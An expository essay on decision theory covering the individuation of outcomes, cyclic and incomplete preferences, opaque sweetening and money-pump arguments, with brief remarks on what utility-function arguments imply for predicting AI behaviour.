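The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that rationality has to limit how finely outcomes are described. His example is a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he sees that choice as cultured. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) retells the example.

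Maurice's preferences are circular, yet his reasons make sense. We can remove the circularity by treating staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice as different outcomes. He then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, the mountains, and staying at home as a coward.

Anyone with cyclic preferences can make them transitive by describing the outcomes more finely. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, and has similar feelings about the other pairs. If we separate "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences become transitive too. If this makes Herb rational, it is hard to see what preferences a transitivity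 requirement could rule out.

Broome answers that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. In his second version, we may distinguish as many outcomes as we like, but a rational agent has to be indifferent between any two that no justifier separates. Either version allows Maurice's preferences to be rational if cowardice really does make staying at home worse. The Allais subject can appeal to his disappointment in the same way.

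The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports a related defence of transitivity by Broome. Suppose someone compares one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty, and ends up with cyclic preferences. If the comparison changes how she perceives a car, the car's description should include that change. If it doesn't, it should not affect how desirable the car is. Either way, she has no good reason to violate transitivity.

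Broome's limit is a problem for followers of David Hume. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two kinds. An extreme Humean believes that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on your finger. A moderate Humean agrees about individual preferences but thinks that some patterns of preferences are irrational. Decision theorists usually hold the moderate view, that people may prefer whatever they like as long as their preferences are consistent.

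Broome argues that a moderate Humean has to either become extreme or stop being a Humean. To call Herb's circular choices irrational, she has to say that he should be indifferent between having a Fiat when one alternative is available and having a Fiat when another is. But then she is calling a particular preference irrational, which a Humean cannot do. If she doesn't say this, she cannot call Herb irrational, or anyone else who makes circular choices.

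The argument seems right about choices, but Broome's solution needs a list of justifiers, and it is not clear where we would get one. Filipović, developing a worry of José Luis Bermúdez, changes Maurice's reason. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to go and see some. Broome ties justifiers to what makes an outcome better or worse, so whether feeling silly is a justifier depends on whether it makes staying at home worse. But to know that, we seem to need to know already whether Maurice may reasonably mind feeling silly. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes another of Bermúdez's objections, that if utility measures how good outcomes really are, we can use the theory to judge people's choices but they cannot use it to make them, because they cannot use that measure in practical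 reasoning.

Money pumps can't settle how finely to describe outcomes either. Suppose Maurice is at home, having turned down a trip to the mountains. He pays a cent to go mountaineering instead, another to exchange the mountains for Rome, and a third to exchange Rome for staying at home. He is home again and three cents poorer. But the last trip he turned down was Rome, so in his own view he has paid three cents to stop being a coward. We can say that he paid for what he could have kept for free only if we have already decided that the two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Filipović makes the general point that money-pump arguments help here only if we assume that the right objects of preference are exchangeable commodities.

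### Preferences that no choice can reveal

Dreier wanted to save moderate Humeanism without a list of justifiers. He distinguished practical preferences, where an agent could choose between the two things, from non-practical preferences, where nobody could offer them as a pair.

Maurice's ranking has four outcomes, with home appearing twice, so there are six possible pairs. Three are practical: home against Rome, Rome against the mountains, and the mountains against home. The other three are not. For example, Maurice can't choose between going mountaineering and staying at home *having passed up Rome*, because if he stayed at home he would be passing up the mountains instead. But he can imagine staying at home without cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer that to the mountains. Dreier thinks people can answer such questions fairly reliably.

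Transitivity applies to these answers. Since Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, he has to prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. If he doesn't, he is irrational after all. He is also irrational if he never cared what he was passing up and hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular. So transitivity constrains his preferences, even though none of his choices could reveal a violation.

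An observer who has only Maurice's behaviour to go on therefore sees only his practical preferences, while any violations would lie among preferences that never lead to a choice. She can ask him about those, but then she has to trust his answers.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (Mamou 2017) offers a counterexample to Dreier. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. If asked whether she would rather stay at home after passing up Rome than go to the mountains, she would probably say no, yet her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

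This is damaging if everyone has to give Maurice's answer, but much less so if each person has to be consistent over the outcomes that she herself distinguishes. Mauricette distinguishes a trip to Rome with homesickness from one without, and needs to prefer the trip without homesickness to staying at home, which she presumably does. Mamou anticipates a reply like this and objects that it would require agents to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational.

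Filipović's objection is harder to answer, because Herb can pass the test too. He likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he may well prefer Fiat in that situation to Volkswagen, and he can have all the other non-practical preferences he needs. Dreier has shown that transitivity is not completely empty, but only people who are careless about their reasons violate it, and someone with thoroughly silly reasons can satisfy it whatever they choose.

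Mamou replies to Broome that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything the agent cares about, and then checks for consistency. Whether the description is a good one is a question for a separate theory. On this view, decision theory is not at fault for leaving Broome's question unanswered, but the question still needs an answer. If the only rule is to include whatever matters to the agent, Herb will include the alternatives he hates to pass up. Filipović concludes that limits on descriptions are too permissive when drawn from the agent's own concerns, while limits from outside need a theory of what it is reasonable to care about. He suggests giving up fine descriptions and accepting that transitivity is required in some areas of life and not in others.

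### Sen on consistency

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen went further than Broome. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that the idea of judging the consistency of choices by looking only at the choices is "essentially confused", and that we always need to know something else, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Mamou credits him with an example about a polite dinner guest. Her host offers her two pieces of fruit and will eat the one she leaves. Between an orange and a big apple, she takes the big apple. Between the orange and a small apple, she takes the orange. Between the two apples, she takes the small one, since it would be rude to take the big one. Her choices form a cycle. There is nothing wrong with these choices if we know about her manners, but the same choices would be a mistake for a shopper trying to get as much fruit as possible.

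In *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?* (1996), Sen granted that economists had practical reasons for using consistency conditions, but thought that any attempt to defend or even interpret the conditions without something external to choice was bound to be flawed.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) brings in the external element without multiplying outcomes. It responds to Sen with a concept of rationality that is conditional on norms. In the guest's case, we could say that she ranks the big apple above the orange and the orange above the small apple, and that a norm forbids her to take the big apple when the alternative is the small one. She takes the best of what the norm permits. This keeps three outcomes and a transitive ranking. Sen's point survives, because an observer free to invent norms after the fact could explain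 any choice from a pair by forbidding the other option.

How much this matters depends partly on what preferences are. Many economists treat a preference as just a disposition to choose. Taken strictly, this view leaves no room for non-practical preferences, so Dreier could not use them to give transitivity content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead think a preference is a kind of judgement, which explains choices and is distinct from them. They can say that someone is inconsistent even when her behaviour does not prove it.

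### Agents who dislike risk

The dispute over redescription returned with the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Buchak argues that a rational agent may care about the overall shape of a gamble as well as each prize and its probability. In her theory, the agent starts from the utility of the worst prize and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. An agent who dislikes risk gives improvements less weight than their probabilities, for example by using r(p) = p².

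Buchak's theory allows the usual Allais choices without splitting any outcomes. Suppose an agent values $0 at 0, $1 million at 100 and $5 million at 200, and weights each improvement by the square of its probability. Gamble A is worth 100. Gamble B gives her a 99% chance of at least $1 million, which adds 0.99² × 100 = 98.01, and a 10% chance of the further improvement to $5 million, which adds 0.10² × 100 = 1. B is therefore worth 99.01, and she chooses A. By the same method, C is worth 1.21 and D is worth 2, so she chooses D.

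Whether she violates independence depends on how we describe what she gets. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended expected utility by including risk in the outcomes. If an agent cares how risky a gamble was, then winning a million in a risky gamble is a different outcome for her from receiving a million for certain. Buchak distinguishes local properties, which belong to particular outcomes, from global properties of a gamble, such as how widely its prizes are spread. Disappointment at drawing ticket 1 is a local property. But someone may dislike a wide spread without thinking that it makes any prize worse once she has it.

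Two people can both choose A over B for different reasons, one because they fear disappointment and the other because they dislike the spread of possible outcomes. Their choices alone don't distinguish them, but a pill that would make them forget what they turned down could. With the pill, the person who fears disappointment has a reason to choose B, while the person who dislikes the spread still prefers A.

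Outcomes can also be redescribed too finely here. Suppose an agent values gambles by any method, and let V(f) be the value she gives to gamble f. We can redescribe each prize as "this prize, won in gamble f" and give it the utility V(f), whichever prize it is. The expected utility of f is then V(f) times the sum of the probabilities, which is 1, so it equals V(f). Every agent who can put numbers on gambles therefore maximizes expected utility, including one who prefers gambles whose names come early in the alphabet. Pettigrew's defence doesn't depend on such crude redescription, because he needs only the differences that the agent cares about. But without some such limit, we learn nothing about how an agent handles risk from the claim that she maximizes expected utility.

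### How close this comes to Shah's construction

Shah's argument that every behaviour maximizes some utility function has the same form as the fine-grained defence of circular choices. For any agent who chooses from pairs, set

V(X/Y) = 1 if she takes X when Y is the alternative, and 0 otherwise.

Each of her choices then maximizes V. Shah's U does the same for actions and histories. In both cases, the outcome includes the circumstances of the choice, so the same outcome never comes up in two different choices. We can therefore find a utility function that fits whatever the agent does. Histories are even finer because they include the date, which we would have to add to V's outcomes to fit someone who takes X on Monday and Y on Tuesday from the same pair.

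The two treat chance differently. In Shah's construction, the probabilities of the results make no difference. In the Allais case, the probabilities matter as much after one outcome is split as they did before, so the agent with the fear of disappointment has to choose in particular ways between other gambles, while Shah's agent could do anything. The closest parallel to Shah's construction is the function that gives every prize in a gamble the value of the whole gamble.

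Wentworth pointed out to Shah that an agent might reveal inconsistent preferences if we could offer it every pair of lotteries over complete histories. Dreier's distinction between practical and non-practical preferences suggests that we could not, even in principle. Offering an agent two histories is itself an event in its history. If neither of the two includes the offer, the agent can't get either exactly as described, and its preference between them is non-practical. It could still have inconsistent preferences of this kind, but we would have to find them by asking it or by examining how it works. Asking often helps with a person, but if we know nothing about an AI's design, its answer is just another action, and the utility function U fits that action as well as any other.

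Even a good rule for individuating outcomes would leave another problem. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, consider the theorems that derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. They grant that the axioms constrain an agent and that the resulting functions are essentially unique, but deny that these functions must describe what the agent believes and wants. Similarly, we could represent a cash machine as a hardworking bank teller without it being one.

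Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves Holmes's preferences as they were. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, but still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, because it depends only on his preferences. Such a change may be psychologically impossible, but if so, that is because desires and preferences are connected in a way that the theorem does not supply. Unlike Shah's objection that a utility function is too easy to find, this one applies even when there is essentially only one.

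Decision theorists and alignment researchers treated the problem differently because they used the axioms for different purposes. Broome, Dreier and Sen wanted to know when we can fairly call someone irrational. They could usually assume that the person had reasons, so they asked which reasons were good enough to distinguish two outcomes. Shah wanted to know what to expect from a machine that nobody had built yet. He needed to know only whether an AI might act as though it preferred one pattern of twitches to another, whether or not that preference was reasonable.

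A justifier is therefore not much help in predicting what an AI will do. Suppose Broome is right that a rational agent must be indifferent between two histories that differ only trivially. We could then call an AI irrational for acting on the difference, but we would still need a reason to think it won't. Wei Dai proposes grouping together the histories that no optimizing process would distinguish. This serves a similar purpose to Broome's principle, but it relies on a guess about how the AI came to be instead of a judgement about what is worth caring about. The two could easily disagree, since a training process that rewarded a robot for twitching in one pattern and not another would distinguish between the patterns even if no one had a reason to prefer either.

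## Incomplete preferences and how they differ from indifference

Although Shah's construction gives a utility function for anything an agent does, no utility function represents the preferences of an agent that violates completeness.

The completeness axiom requires X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X for every pair of lotteries X and Y. An agent that satisfies it may prefer either lottery or be indifferent between them, but it cannot have what decision theorists call a preferential gap, where neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds.

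### The sweetening test

Someone with a gap in their preferences and someone who is indifferent may both say they have no preference between two options. We can tell them apart by making one option slightly better.

Suppose Ann can have either of two pots, each containing ten one-dollar bills, and doesn't prefer either. If we add a dollar to one pot, she will want that one. She was indifferent, so any improvement to one pot, however small, is enough to make her prefer it.

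Now suppose Ann can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and again doesn't prefer either. She would rather have the egg and a dollar than the egg alone, but she may still have no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album. If so, she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. She can't be indifferent between them, because then, by transitivity, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album.

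Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls this attitude insensitive to mild sweetening. The sweetening has to be mild, because Ann would presumably take the egg if it came with a million dollars. She also has to care about the dollar, or her failure to respond to it would show nothing.

The test doesn't distinguish a gap from a preference that Ann hasn't discovered yet. If she prefers the album but hasn't worked this out, an extra dollar won't settle the question for her either. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, argues that in at least some hard choices we would still have no preference after more reflection.

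### Why having to choose is not enough

Ann has to do something when we offer her the egg and the album, even if she takes neither, but that doesn't mean she ranks them. If she picks the egg arbitrarily, we learn only that she was willing to take it, and she would also have been willing if she were indifferent.

If Ann takes the egg on some days and the album on others, she could be indifferent or have a gap. To find out which, an observer would need to add the dollar to the egg and see whether she still sometimes takes the album. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a general version of this test. An agent that doesn't mind which of several options it picks has a gap if we can improve one of them and it still doesn't mind. Ann might also take the album every time out of habit, and then her choices would look just like those of someone who prefers it.

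### Whether gaps are irrational

The game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage that Lederman quotes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). Aumann thought the other axioms also described real life inaccurately. But he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose, because he doubted that rationality demands a definite comparison between all possible lotteries.

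Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend incomplete preferences with an example. Your mother is in the path of a flood, your father is in the path of an avalanche, and you can save only one of them. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to the families of flood victims but not avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not. If you had been indifferent between saving your mother and saving your father, this would be a conclusive reason to save your father. Bales and colleagues think that, for at least some people, it clearly isn't. They make the same point about a choice between bowling and a picnic, where a ten-cent rise in the tram fare to the picnic need not be a conclusive reason to go bowling.

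They also argue that completeness is too demanding for finite agents. Our actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, and keeping preferences over all of them consistent might take infinite computing power. This argument is weaker, because a short rule such as "more money is better" ranks infinitely many outcomes. It applies better to agents with many different concerns and no rule for trading them off, but gaps in those agents' preferences already seemed plausible.

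### Rational choice with a set of utility functions

No single utility function can represent a gap. As Bales and colleagues point out, a utility function assigns a real number to each outcome, and any two real numbers are comparable. Ann's number for the album would have to be higher than, lower than or equal to her number for the egg.

One can give up completeness and keep the rest of the theory. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but does not assume that any two options are comparable. In a 1964 correction, he reported that one of the theorems was false as stated and showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the agent's preferences.

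Later economists developed the idea of using several utility functions at once. The main result, from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), is that if an agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that X ≽ Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. The theorem needs a technical condition on the set of prizes, which any finite set meets. Dubra and colleagues also show that the set of functions is essentially unique.

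Two functions are enough for Ann:

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 100 | 60 |
| Egg and $1 | 101 | 61 |
| Album | 60 | 100 |

Both functions rank the egg plus a dollar above the egg alone, so Ann prefers it. One function ranks the album above the egg and the other ranks it below, even after we add the dollar to the egg, so she has a gap between the album and the egg with or without the dollar. If both functions had given the egg and the album equal numbers, she would have been indifferent between them.

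We can also use the functions to work out how much sweetening Ann would need. Suppose each further dollar adds 1 to both. An egg with $41 scores 141 and 101, which beats the album on both functions, while an egg with $39 scores 139 and 99, which doesn't. In effect, Ann values the album at somewhere between $40 less and $40 more than the egg, with no exact figure in mind.

This gives Ann her preferences, but she still needs a rule for choosing when the functions disagree. Bales and colleagues find it plausible that, when she knows what each option will bring, she should choose one that isn't worse than any other. Under this rule, she may take the album or the egg with the dollar from the three options in the table, but not the egg alone. They acknowledge that an agent following only this rule is open to a money pump. Ann could also always choose by u₁. She would then never choose against her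 preferences, but u₁ would wrongly imply that she prefers the egg to the album.

A gap can also come from unsettled beliefs. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, starts from a theory that derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences, then drops the completeness axiom and strengthens one other. The agent is then represented by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function. Such an agent might have no preference between two bets because it has no exact probability for rain, even if it knows exactly how much it wants each prize.

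### Opaque sweetening

The set of functions runs into difficulty when we combine gaps with chance. In Hare's puzzle, someone flips a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. Ann knows about the dollar but not how the coin landed.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg | Album |
| Right box | Album and $1 | Egg and $1 |

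Both of Ann's functions give the left box an expected utility of 80 and the right box 81, so she prefers the right box. The right box would also have the higher expected utility under any other pair of functions, as long as both assign some value to the dollar. But Ann knows that if she looked inside the boxes, she would no longer prefer either one, whichever way the coin had landed.

This can't happen with complete preferences. If Ann could compare every pair of prizes and never preferred the prize in the right box, the left box would be at least as good whether the coin landed heads or tails, and she would have no reason to insist on the right one.

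Hare leans towards a theory that requires Ann to take the right-hand box. The theory allows a choice if at least one consistent way of filling in her missing preferences gives it the highest expected utility. The right-hand box has the higher expected utility on every consistent way of filling them in.

Bales and colleagues think she may take either box. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, on which an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than the result of any alternative. (The principle is limited to cases where the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the different possibilities are.)

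Hare argued that the dollar gives Ann a reason to take the right box, and that she has no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues reply that we can't break outcomes into parts and count each part as a reason. They imagine someone who has lost everything in a fire and must choose between two boxes from a charity. A coin toss determined which box contains a voucher for a suit shop and which contains one for a casual clothes shop. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left box, and each box also contains a suit. If it landed tails, the vouchers are swapped and there are no suits. The right box contains a dollar either way. He wants a suit and a casual voucher together far more than any other combination, and only the left box might contain both, so he should take the left box. But if we counted the parts separately, we would tell him to take the right box, because each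 box offers a 50% chance of each voucher and a 50% chance of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar.

This is a good reply to the argument from reasons, but it doesn't show that Ann may take the left box. The charity's boxes offer different chances of complete outcomes, since the right one can't yield a suit with a casual voucher. In Ann's case, each outcome of the left box has an equally likely counterpart in the right box that is a dollar better.

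Bales and colleagues also object that Hare's verdict is too sensitive to the odds. Suppose the egg is in the right box with probability p. Then the right box has the higher expected utility under u₁ only if p is above 48.75%, and under u₂ only if p is below 51.25%. If a die decides, so that p is 1/6, the left box is better under u₁ and the right box is better under u₂. Ann may then take either, even though the right box still contains the extra dollar. Hare could answer that the dollar is no longer the only difference. The left box now probably contains the egg and the right box probably contains the album, and Ann has no preference between those.

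### The case for the right box

Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that Ann must prefer the right box. They defend the principle of stochastic dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely as the second to yield something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome the first is more likely to. Ralf Bader had already argued in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) for applying the principle when some outcomes are not comparable.

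Their argument starts with prizes that Ann can compare. In this version of it, she draws one of three equally likely tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Egg | Album | Nothing |
| G₂ | Nothing | Album | Egg |
| G₃ | Album | Nothing | Egg |
| G₄ | Album | Egg | Nothing |

Each step from one gamble to the next swaps the prizes on two tickets, and one of those prizes is always "nothing". The egg and the album are both clearly better than nothing, and Ann shouldn't care which of two equally likely tickets wins her the egg and which wins her nothing. She can ignore the ticket that stays the same, by the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. So she is indifferent between G₁ and G₂, between G₂ and G₃, and between G₃ and G₄, and therefore, by transitivity, between G₁ and G₄.

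Both G₁ and G₄ give nothing on ticket 3, so she can ignore that ticket too. She is therefore indifferent between having the egg on ticket 1 and the album on ticket 2, and having the reverse. She is likewise indifferent to whether the left box holds the egg on heads and the album on tails, or the reverse. The right box is the reversed box with a dollar added, and she prefers it to the reversed box however the coin lands, so she must also prefer it to the left box.

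Anyone who still thinks Ann may take either box has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or the claim that it doesn't matter which ticket wins when the prizes are comparable. People who defend the usual Allais choices already reject the sure-thing principle, but the argument is hard to reject for anyone who has given up only completeness.

Francis and Gustafsson also explain why it doesn't matter what Ann would think if she looked inside the boxes. Suppose she can choose between getting a dollar if a coin lands heads and getting a dollar if it lands tails. She knows she won't be indifferent once she sees how the coin lands, but she should be indifferent now. So we can't always adopt the attitudes we know we would have with full information.

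### Gambles whose prizes nobody prefers

Lederman agrees that Ann should take the right box, but he doubts that a set of utility functions is the right account of choice under risk. His example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She isn't put off by risk, and each extra marble or matchstick is worth as much to her as the last. A coin flip will decide between two trades. On heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. On tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what she has, nor is she indifferent between trading and keeping it.

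Suppose one of Mira's functions assigns 4 to a matchstick and 1 to a marble, and the other does the reverse. The first function gives the heads trade a value of 16 − 2 = 14 and the tails trade a value of 4 − 8 = −4, for an average of 5. The second function swaps these two values, so its average is also 5. Keeping what she has is worth 0, so the coin flip scores higher on both functions. Mira therefore prefers the coin flip to keeping what she has, although she doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what she has.

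Lederman finds this bizarre, since Mira doesn't care about gambling for its own sake. He proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, under which an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Mira's preference for the coin flip violates this axiom. Ann's preference for the right box satisfies it, because the right box may contain an egg and a dollar, which she prefers to the egg alone that the left box may contain.

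But Negative Dominance conflicts with independence. Lederman's proof assumes only that Mira is indifferent between a gamble on one kind of object and its average:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is as good to Mira as what she has, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.
2. By independence, a gamble with equal chances of all four results is also as good as what she has.
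3. We improve this gamble by adding four marbles to the loss of matchsticks and four matchsticks to the loss of marbles. She now prefers it to what she has.
4. In the improved gamble, two of the results bring four marbles, one with no change in matchsticks and one with a loss of four. They average out to the tails trade. The other two average out to the heads trade.
5. By independence again, the improved gamble is as good as the coin flip between the trades. So she prefers the coin flip to what she has.

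Lederman constructs a theory that gives up independence for some gambles and keeps both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance. He proves that the theory is consistent but isn't sure that it is correct. He finds Competitiveness harder to defend, because it conflicts with the proof's starting assumption even without independence. Suppose Mira can choose between two gambles on the same coin. In one, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In the other, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The marble gamble is worth one marble on average and the matchstick gamble is worth nothing, so she should prefer the marble gamble. But she has no preference between the two results on heads, or between the two results on tails, so Competitiveness allows her to choose either gamble.

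Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with an example about a job. One contract offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays steadily would presumably prefer the fixed contract, since it is better than the average in both respects. But she might not prefer it to either of the other two contracts if that contract were guaranteed. The example is strong, but Lederman's complaint about averages applies to it too, because nobody receives the average. She will end up with one of two contracts, neither of which she thinks is worse than the fixed one.

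Puzzles like these are a drawback of giving up completeness, and Francis and Gustafsson think it's far from clear that gaps are rational. But the boxes don't show that a gap made Ann lose anything. If she takes the left box, she gets something she doesn't think is worse than what was in the other one.

### Representing preferences and representing behaviour

Shah thinks a utility function is too easy to find, while critics of completeness think there may be none. Both can be right, because Shah asks only for a function that fits an agent's behaviour, while the critics have in mind one that fits its preference relation, which includes its attitudes to options it may never choose between.

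Suppose Ann chooses an egg over an album on Monday, and the album over the egg plus a dollar on Tuesday. On both days she has a preferential gap between the options and picks arbitrarily. No utility function fits her preferences, because any number for the album would imply a preference or an indifference that she doesn't have. But Shah's construction fits her behaviour by assigning 1 to taking the egg on Monday, 1 to taking the album on Tuesday, and 0 to everything else. This function falsely implies that she preferred the egg on Monday, but nothing she did contradicts it.

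Ann's behaviour fits a utility function only because we treated Monday's album and Tuesday's album as different outcomes. If they are the same outcome, the egg must score at least as high as the album, and the album at least as high as the egg with the dollar. The egg must then score at least as high as the egg with the dollar, although she prefers the egg with the dollar.

Describing outcomes more finely can remove a cycle from an agent's preferences, but it can't remove a gap, which is a pair of outcomes the agent neither ranks nor is indifferent between. Dreier's defence of circular choices turns three options into six outcomes. These make 15 pairs, of which only three could come up as choices, but completeness requires a preference or indifference for all 15. An observer who cares only about behaviour can rank the other 12 pairs in any way that keeps the whole ranking transitive, but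 one who wants to know the agent's actual preferences can't invent them.

Lederman draws a related distinction between psychological preferences, which are naturally taken to be incomplete, and revealed preferences, which are not. We get completeness very easily if we define an AI's preferences by what it chooses, but they may well have gaps if they are a feature of how it works. We could represent an AI with attitudes like Ann's as an expected-utility maximizer based on its behaviour, but not based on its psychological preferences.

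## Money pumps against incomplete preferences, and policies that avoid them

Ann's gap between the egg and the album does her no harm when she chooses between two closed boxes, but it might lose her a dollar when she trades. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She can exchange both for the album, and then exchange the album for the egg alone. Her preferences allow the first trade because she doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, and the second because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg. If she makes both trades, she has given away a dollar for nothing, even though she knew about both offers from the start.

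The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines it in detail. Ann prefers the egg with the dollar (A) to the egg alone (A⁻) and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them, so two choices that her preferences permit can take her from A to A⁻.

### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. Chang's pump is non-forcing because rationality allows Ann to keep the album. If she does, the exploiter has only swapped an album for an egg and a dollar, which he may not have wanted to do.

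Circular preferences expose an agent to a forcing pump, even if it plans ahead. The customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion can escape Yudkowsky's series of trades by foreseeing where it leads. But Gustafsson arranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. She starts with a slice of onion pizza and gets up to three offers, and the trading ends as soon as she accepts one:

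1. She can pay a cent and keep the onion slice.
2. She can exchange the onion slice for pineapple.
3. She can exchange the onion slice for mushroom.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers mushroom to onion. If she refused the second offer, she would therefore end up with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she would accept the second offer. If she refused the first offer, she would therefore end up with pineapple. She would rather have onion, even if it costs her a cent, so she accepts the first offer and pays. She could have kept her onion slice and the cent by refusing all three offers.

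### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson wants a pump that works on Ann in the same way. He begins by arguing that she shouldn't make even the first trade in Chang's pump.

If Ann makes both trades, she has paid for something she could have kept for free, which Gustafsson takes to be irrational. He argues that if a series of choices is irrational, and nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs or preferences, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then Ann can have only the album or the egg, and she prefers neither to the other, so it must be the first. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does later, so the first trade is irrational even if she goes on to keep the album.

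He generalizes this into a rule of precaution, under which it is irrational to choose X over Y if X might lead to something worse than Y might, and Y couldn't lead to anything worse than X might. An option "might" lead to any result that the agent could reach from it through later choices that aren't irrational.

The precaution protects Ann from Chang's pump, but it exposes her to another one. Suppose she starts with the egg and $2 and gets up to four offers. As before, trading ends when she accepts one. She has a gap between the egg and the album even if either comes with an extra dollar or two.

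| Offer | What she gets if she accepts | What she might get if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg and $1 | Egg, or album and $1 |
| 2 | Egg | Album and $1 |
| 3 | Album and $1 | Egg and $2, or album |
| 4 | Album | Egg and $2 |

We can fill in the last column from the bottom up. At the fourth offer, Ann has no preference between the album and the egg with $2, so she might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album alone, which is worse than the album and $1, or with the egg and $2, which she doesn't prefer to the album and $1. Under the precaution, she should therefore accept the third offer.

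So at the second offer, she is choosing between the egg alone and the album with $1, and she might choose either because she has no preference. If she refuses the first offer, then, she could end up with the egg alone, which is worse than the egg and $1, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to the egg and $1. The precaution therefore requires her to accept the first offer. She pays a dollar, although she could have kept the egg and both dollars by refusing both offers.

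The argument relies on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at some point can't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. By the time Ann gets the fourth offer, she has refused the album with a dollar. If this gave her a reason not to accept the album without the dollar, she would keep the egg and $2, and refusing the third offer would carry no risk. The rest of the pump would then fail too. Separability rules out that reason, because the album with the dollar is no longer available.

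Gustafsson also assumes that if a gap remains after one option is made slightly worse, it would remain if the other were made slightly worse instead. He also holds that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely the agent is to face it.

His case for the rest of expected utility theory depends on this pump. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. (He calls the last of these "almost" a money-pump argument, since the exploiter has to accept a tiny chance of giving something up.) If the pump for completeness fails, he still has the pump against circular strict preferences, which doesn't assume that the agent can rank every pair of options. But avoiding such circles is much less than an agent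 needs to have a utility function.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent could try to avoid a money pump by making a plan and sticking to it. The pizza customer could plan to refuse all three offers. But if she reached the third, she would have to turn down mushroom even though she prefers it to onion, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against your own preference.

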